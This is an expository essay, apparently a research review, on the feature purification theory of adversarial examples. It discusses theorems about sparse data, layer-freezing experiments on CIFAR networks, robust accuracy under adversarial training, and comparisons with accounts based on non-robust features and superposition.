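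Theorem 5.4 gives a result with the same structure for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. After clean training, the network fails against perturbations of radius about $k^{-2}$, while after adversarial training it withstands a radius of about $k^{-1.75}$. For $k = 100$, ignoring constants, these radii are about 0.0001 and 0.0003.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

A perturbation built for one network often fools another trained separately. The perturbation in Theorem 5.1 depends on the dictionary, the labelling rule and the label, but not on the network. In two networks with different random initializations, different neurons learn each direction, but both networks accumulate $Mw^\star$, so the same perturbation fools both.

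*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sparse dictionary. For training sets whose points are almost perpendicular, it proves that a single perturbation works on every two-layer network that training might converge to under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In both accounts, perturbations transfer between networks because the data and the training method determine the weak direction.

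### Why simpler models cannot be robust

As the linear row of the table shows, models without thresholds respond to tiny changes in every direction, while a thresholded network ignores them wherever the pattern is absent. For this data, no linear classifier can withstand perturbations much longer than $1/\sqrt d$, but a thresholded network can withstand any perturbation much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$.

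Allen-Zhu and Li extend this to richer models in Theorem 5.6. They take the easiest version of the problem, with no noise and $M$ equal to the identity, so that a linear classifier labels every clean input correctly. They then let an attacker change each input value by up to $k^{-100}$, where $k$ is a sufficiently small power of $d$. Under this attack, any predictor based on the network's neural tangent kernel is wrong on at least about half of the inputs, and so is any polynomial of constant degree.

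Low-degree polynomials fail because they can't be flat near zero and then rise steeply. The tangent kernel also fails, even though its features contain thresholds, because each threshold applies to a randomly weighted mix of all the directions and so can't suppress one direction at a time. In the proof, a small random perturbation of the input smooths these features until the predictor behaves much like a polynomial.

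Theorists still study linear models because training them adversarially is a convex problem. For example, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses how adversarial logistic regression approaches its most robust direction; an earlier proof required step sizes exponentially small in $\sqrt d$. But even the most robust linear classifier is fragile on sparse data.

### How much depends on the set-up

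The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and every output weight fixed at 1, so any gain in robustness has to come from the hidden weights. Allen-Zhu and Li leave deeper networks to future work.

A more questionable choice is to raise all the thresholds together on a fixed schedule instead of learning them. Allen-Zhu and Li reply that gradient descent would raise the thresholds by itself if the noise had large enough spikes, but they omit the proof. They also point out that neurons in real networks respond to fewer inputs as training goes on. Their best reply is that clean training fails even with well-chosen thresholds. That is convincing for Theorem 5.1 but not for Theorem 5.3, because the thresholds make a robust network possible, and the schedule provides them without any learning.

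Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from a clean-trained network, though in practice it usually starts from random weights. Their choice lets them compare each neuron before and after adversarial training. Two separately trained networks can compute similar functions with quite different weights, and nobody knows how to match them up. In their tests on a ResNet, the two starts gave almost the same robust accuracy. They expect, but don't prove, that adversarial training from random weights avoids the dense mixtures altogether. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the dense-mixture account to explain why clean training can help adversarial training.

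### When ordinary training is already robust

The result also depends on sparsity. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that clean training reaches the best possible robustness on some other kinds of data, such as certain mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels. Later proofs show that the robustness clean training achieves depends heavily on the details of the setup.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied inputs with two labels that fall into $k$ clusters, whose centres are perpendicular and at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. They proved that gradient descent turns each ReLU neuron into an average of all the cluster centres that share its label. Perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ then fool the network on nearly every input, although a network with one neuron per cluster could withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, these sizes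 are about 18 and 55, ignoring constants. The average makes up the whole neuron, not a small residue. When they labelled each point with its cluster instead, ordinary training separated the neurons, and the network withstood perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

The activation function can also affect whether ordinary training produces a robust classifier. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that ordinary training finds an optimally robust two-label classifier for a mixture of Gaussians if the network uses a polynomial form of ReLU. Their proof is for gradient flow, so it doesn't show how many steps ordinary gradient descent would need.

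That number can be very large. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed two ReLU neurons and two training points. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, but after $t$ steps the remaining gap is of order $1/\ln t$. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

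### Does adversarial training add or remove features?

Allen-Zhu and Li's principle is that adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features, and neither learns new robust ones nor removes non-robust ones. This isn't true in a later paper co-written by Yuanzhi Li, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), which divides each input into patches. Each class has two features, a strong robust one that appears in few patches and a weak non-robust one that appears in many.

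Their simulation has one patch with a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches with a non-robust feature of strength 1. Early in training, each feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. Clean training therefore learns the non-robust feature first. Once the network can classify the training data using that feature, the loss is close to zero and the robust feature hardly grows.

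Adversarial training from random weights begins the same way, but the attacker can change each value by up to 1.2, enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 but not one of strength 2. When the network comes to rely on the non-robust feature, the attack cancels that feature and stops its growth. The robust feature keeps growing and eventually dominates. Li and Li prove that, on this data, robust accuracy is almost zero after clean training and almost perfect after adversarial training.

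The two accounts disagree about whether adversarial training adds features. In Li and Li's model, it learns a robust feature that clean training largely neglects. The accounts are closer on removing features, since the non-robust feature in that model stops growing and falls behind the robust one but doesn't disappear. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) goes further and reports that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features.

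Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Li and Li's data includes a non-robust feature, while the sparse coding model has none to remove, because every dictionary direction is robust by itself and only the mixture is fragile. The starting points also differ, and Li and Li don't analyse adversarial training of a network that has already finished clean training. The "neither learn nor remove" principle is therefore best read as a result about sparse data and networks that start from clean training, not as a general law of adversarial training.

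### Purification beyond one training run

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, also find purification. They keep the sparse coding model but study which networks minimise the clean and adversarial losses, not how training reaches them. Many networks come close to the lowest clean loss, including some whose neurons mix several patterns. In networks close to the lowest adversarial loss, all but a vanishing share of neurons respond to a single pattern.

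An attacker can exploit every pattern that a responding neuron contains, whether or not the input contains it. If each neuron mixes 25 patterns, an attack can be about five times as effective. Xing and colleagues limit how many patterns a neuron can contain and give them all similar weights, so these impurities are not quite dense mixtures. Their result still shows that purification doesn't depend on Allen-Zhu and Li's algorithm or starting point.

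Xing and colleagues also extend feature purification to contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data to tell whether two views show the same object. Adversarial training purifies the neurons there too, almost entirely through the pairs that show different objects. If the pre-trained neurons are pure, ordinary training on a later task is enough for robustness. This matters in practice because adversarial training is slow. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, they cite 20 hours, against one hour for clean training.

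For some targets, the hidden layer needs no purification. In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024) consider targets that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. They prove that these directions are also the best ones for robust prediction under squared error, if the input's components along them are independent of the rest of the input. A learner can therefore find the features by standard training and adjust only the output layer for robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem doesn't cover this option because it holds the output weights fixed.

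Their theorem also assumes plenty of data, so it doesn't cover a common failure called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new inputs peaks during adversarial training and then declines. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that a network can become accurate on new clean inputs but robust only on the training set. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the decline to training examples whose robust features the network can't represent. In their model, a student network learns from a robust teacher network. If the teacher is confident about such examples, the student can fit them only by memorising their noise, which eventually outweighs the robust feature it learned. The number of these examples can be tiny, growing no faster than $\log d$. A teacher that is uncertain about them prevents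 this.

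## What experiments on image networks show

Allen-Zhu and Li tested both mechanisms on the CIFAR photographs, using ReLU networks of up to 34 layers. Their theorems don't cover such networks, so these experiments are the main evidence that either mechanism matters outside the constructed examples.

### Freezing layers that trained alone

If higher layers correct lower ones, lower layers trained alone should learn worse features. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-5, a 34-layer ResNet with most layers five times the usual width. They trained only the lowest layers, froze them, and then trained the rest of the network.

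The first 17 layers reached 76.0% accuracy by themselves. With those layers frozen and the rest of the network added, accuracy was 75.2%, so the extra layers didn't help. Allen-Zhu and Li then unfroze some of the 17 layers and let them train again. Accuracy rose to 76.9% with four retrained layers, 78.9% with six and 79.2% with eight. Training all the layers gave 79.0%.

Freezing fewer layers also leaves more of the network free to learn, which might raise accuracy by itself. The same results include a fairer comparison, in which the first nine layers are always frozen and only the number of layers trained together beforehand varies.

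| Layers trained together before the freeze | Accuracy with the first nine frozen |
|---|---|
| 9 | 69.8% |
| 11 | 71.5% |
| 13 | 75.2% |
| 15 | 78.0% |
| 17 | 79.2% |

The final network lost more than nine percentage points of accuracy when nine of its lower layers had trained alone, but none when they had trained with eight layers above them. So the lower features are better when higher layers train alongside them. Eight higher layers aren't always enough, though. Freezing the first 13 layers of a group of 21 gave 77.6% accuracy, against 79.1% for full training.

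The correction seems to be small. Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weight vector with and without correction, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The average for the first 17 layers was 0.967. The average between the random starting weights and the trained weights was only 0.034, which is very far from the tangent-kernel picture, in which features barely move.

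However, the cosine of 0.967 is partly the result of a penalty. The fully trained network started from random weights, but the penalty kept its lower layers close to the weights they had learned alone. Without some such penalty, the same feature could appear in a different neuron, and the comparison would mean little. The figure therefore shows that a fully accurate network exists near the uncorrected weights, but not that ordinary training would lead there. Even with a cosine of 0.967, about a quarter of the vector's length is in new directions.

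### Less over-fitting, or layers that suit each other?

Freezing layers can lower accuracy for another reason. In *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues copied the lower layers of a fully trained network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the same task. Accuracy fell when they cut the network in the middle, but recovered when they let the copied layers train too. They concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other in ways that new upper layers can't relearn alone. The frozen layers had already trained with higher ones, so missing backward correction doesn't explain the drop.

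Lost coordination between layers can't explain the 69.8% in the table either, because those nine layers were never trained together with higher layers. The 79.2% is also hard to explain by lost coordination alone if the layers above the frozen nine restarted from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li specify a random restart for the basic test, but not explicitly for the version with retrained layers.

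Better features don't necessarily mean less over-fitting. Allen-Zhu and Li claim that the higher layers take over the complicated part of the signal, so the lower layers stop fitting it. But the accuracy figures would look the same if lower layers trained alone discarded information that the higher layers need, and joint training preserved it.

The most relevant evidence comes from other researchers' earlier experiments, cited by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which ResNets performed about as well when error signals reached the lower layers only through the skip connections and not through the higher layers' weights. Under this restriction, gradient descent can't directly shape a lower feature to suit the weights above it, but the higher layers still subtract from the error what they have learned. This makes subtraction a plausible main mechanism, though it doesn't show what the lower layers had over-fitted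 to.

### Layer-by-layer training

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared layer-by-layer training with joint training on several ResNets and VGG networks (an older design without skip connections). In the layer-by-layer version, they trained each layer under a linear classifier, which they then discarded. For ResNets, they treated each block of two convolutional layers as one layer. The joint version followed nearly the same schedule but never froze any layers.

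Layer-by-layer training was worse from the second hidden layer onwards. In moderately wide networks, it stopped improving after a depth of about three. The joint version did almost exactly as well as training from scratch, so the staged schedule didn't cause the gap. This result also supports the staged unlocking of layers in the theorem's algorithm.

In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) got much better results from greedy training by training each layer with a small temporary network on top instead of a linear classifier. Using temporary networks of up to three hidden layers, they trained an 11-layer VGG network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and matched the accuracy of joint training.

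Allen-Zhu and Li reply that training a layer beneath a temporary network already counts as hierarchical learning, because the temporary network can correct the layer. Their reply is testable, though it sounds like a convenient redefinition. If they are right, deeper temporary networks should give better features, and Belilovsky and colleagues found that they do. But this result also narrows the claim, because it shows that the higher layers a lower layer needs while it trains don't have to be the ones in the finished network, and that nothing has to correct the lower layer after it is frozen.

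### Does the information gap exist in photographs?

To test whether deeper layers contribute less, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a wide ResNet at 16 depths, removing blocks from the top. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of images correctly, while going from depth 7 to depth 8 added less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, a network with three hidden layers ranked the correct label among its top ten guesses for 86.64% of images, which for those images narrows the remaining candidates from a hundred to ten.

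The freezing experiment gives a finer picture. These are the CIFAR-100 accuracies when only the lowest layers train:

| Layers trained | Accuracy | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | – |
| 3 | 41.1% | 25.1 |
| 5 | 58.5% | 17.4 |
| 7 | 64.0% | 5.5 |
| 9 | 67.3% | 3.3 |
| 11 | 68.0% | 0.7 |
| 13 | 72.0% | 4.0 |
| 15 | 74.8% | 2.8 |
| 17 | 76.0% | 1.2 |

The gains shrink overall, but not steadily. Layers 2 and 3 add more than layer 1, and layers 12 and 13 add 4 points after the previous pair added only 0.7. That 4-point gain comes where the next, wider part of the network begins. So photographs have a gap in the loose sense that deep layers matter for fewer images, but without the steady decline that the theorem requires.

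### Why the correction pictures needed adversarial training

Allen-Zhu and Li found evidence for correction in AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. They connected every layer directly to the output, as in their theorems, and trained only the first layer for 80 passes through the data, until its features had stopped changing much. When they then trained all five layers for another 120 passes, the first layer's features visibly improved.

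First-layer weights can be displayed directly as small colour patches. To picture a deeper neuron, Allen-Zhu and Li started from a random image and changed it over 2,000 gradient steps to activate that neuron as strongly as possible. In ordinarily trained networks, this produced what looked like high-frequency noise. They therefore used adversarially trained networks for the deep-feature pictures in the first paper, so those pictures are evidence of correction only under adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 freezing results above, however, come from ordinary training.

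*Feature Purification* attributes the noise to the neuron's dense mixture, which is visually meaningless, because a picture that excites the neuron as much as possible also excites the mixture. Other researchers had already obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary networks by suppressing high frequencies or shifting the image during the search. Their results fit the idea that an ordinary neuron contains a sensible feature with noise added to it, but they don't show that the noise is a dense mixture.

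### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The basic effect that purification has to explain is large. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which takes several gradient steps on the image while keeping the total change within a limit. A limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Limit on the perturbation | Clean training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training from clean-trained weights |
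|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per value | 0.0% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| 8/255 per value | 0.0% | 45.7% | 46.0% |
| Length 0.5 | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| Length 1 | 0.0% | 42.3% | 42.2% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which the theorems don't predict. With perturbations of size 8/255, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 71.6% when adversarial training started from random weights, and to 73.7% when it started from weights already trained on unaltered images. In the sparse coding model, an adversarially trained network is nearly perfect on both unaltered and perturbed inputs.

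The attack at 8/255 took only seven steps, so a stronger one would probably lower these figures. Later networks are much more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy at 8/255 against AutoAttack, a tougher, standard combination of attacks. They used more computation and synthetic training images, and estimated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling.

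### How much adversarial training changes a neuron

If the feature purification hypothesis is right, adversarial training should change each neuron only slightly. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, Allen-Zhu and Li found that most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8. By comparison, the similarity between trained weights and their random starting values was mostly below 0.2, as was the similarity between different neurons. So adversarial training largely kept the features the networks had learned in clean training.

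"Slightly" understates the change, however. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, so the component in new directions is 60% as long as the whole vector. The theorem predicts a cosine that approaches 1. Real networks may contain larger impurities than the model does, or adversarial training may do more than remove impurities.

To look at deeper layers one at a time, Allen-Zhu and Li used a three-stage test on ResNet-34:

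1. They trained the whole network adversarially for 50 passes through the data.
2. They froze the layers below a chosen one, reset that layer and everything above it to random weights, and trained these on clean images for 50 passes.
3. They trained the same unfrozen layers adversarially until accuracy matched the end of the first stage.

After the layers from a chosen one upward were trained on clean images alone, robust accuracy was 0%, even though every layer below was still adversarially trained. Allen-Zhu and Li ran this test with the chosen layer as high as the 29th of 31. Robust features in the lower layers evidently don't protect a network whose upper layers train only on clean images, which fits the idea that clean training creates new weaknesses in whichever layers it trains.

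The third stage was deliberately ended early because further training could change individual neurons too much, or even make two of them swap places. Stopping early is sensible when comparing individual neurons, but it also makes a high cosine similarity more likely.

### Sparse images and dense perturbations

Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether real images resemble the sparse coding model. They rebuilt each of 100 images as a weighted sum of a network's features, using Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Clean-trained features gave sparse reconstructions, and adversarially trained features gave even sparser ones, as one would expect if those features were purer.

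Allen-Zhu and Li then rebuilt adversarial perturbations from features learned through adversarial training. Perturbations designed against a clean-trained network needed many more of these features than those designed against an adversarially trained one. The features could still represent the clean network's perturbations almost exactly, with a regression error below 0.00005 for AlexNet, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain the difference.

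This is the closest the experiments come to showing a dense mixture, but I give it only moderate weight. An attack on an adversarially trained network follows that network's own gradient, which is built from its features, so we should partly expect a sparse reconstruction from such features. The density of the clean network's perturbations is more informative.

### A low-rank change is enough

In the simplified formula for a clean-trained neuron, all the mixtures point in nearly the same direction, $Mw^\star$. Removing them means subtracting some multiple of that direction from each neuron, which is a rank-one change to the weight matrix (a single column multiplied by a single row). If mixtures cause most of the weakness, a low-rank update should be enough to remove it, and a later version of the purification paper reports that it is.

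Low-rank updates later became a standard way to adapt large language models through LoRA, a method introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021). Allen-Zhu and Li co-wrote the LoRA paper, which cites the purification result only briefly, as a theoretical suggestion that low-rank adaptation can help with adversarial training.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weakness comes from the data, because images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns.

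In their best-known experiment, they perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images.

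This is consistent with dense mixtures. In the sparse coding model, the harmful direction $Mw^\star$ is correlated with the label, and predicts it perfectly when there is little noise. So a network trained on relabelled images from that model would probably learn this direction and do well on ordinary inputs too.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain with mixtures. They rebuilt the training images so that they contained only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness. If gradient descent adds mixtures whenever inputs are sparse, it should have added them here too, unless the rebuilding also removed the correlations that produce them.

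### Interference between features

A more recent explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one partly activates others. An attacker can exploit this interference by combining many small overlaps.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests on small models where the researchers control the amount of superposition. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they packed more features into the same number of dimensions. Without superposition, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because the only way to change the predicted class was to turn the input into a real member of the other class. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not alter that class's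 inputs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that the average interference between features was about twice as high in non-robust models as in robust ones. Clean inputs activated few features in both kinds of model, but adversarial inputs activated many interfering features only in the non-robust models.

That difference is equally consistent with dense mixtures. Neurons that share a mixture overlap even if their main directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example with a million dimensions, each mixture has length 0.1, so any two neurons overlap by about 0.01, whereas pure neurons don't overlap at all. Purification would lower the measured interference without changing how many features the network stores.

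The fact that attacks transfer between networks doesn't show which explanation is right either, because networks trained on similar data could share a mixture direction, a set of fragile but predictive patterns, or an arrangement of overlapping features.

The clearest disagreement is about networks with room for every feature. Allen-Zhu and Li chose a dictionary of perpendicular directions, with no more directions than the input has dimensions, so that overlap between features couldn't be the cause. They prove that clean training still leaves the network vulnerable. Adversarial examples can therefore arise without superposition, even though removing superposition stopped them in the small models. Long clean training on sparse inputs, in a network with a dimension for each feature, would test which result carries over to more realistic settings.
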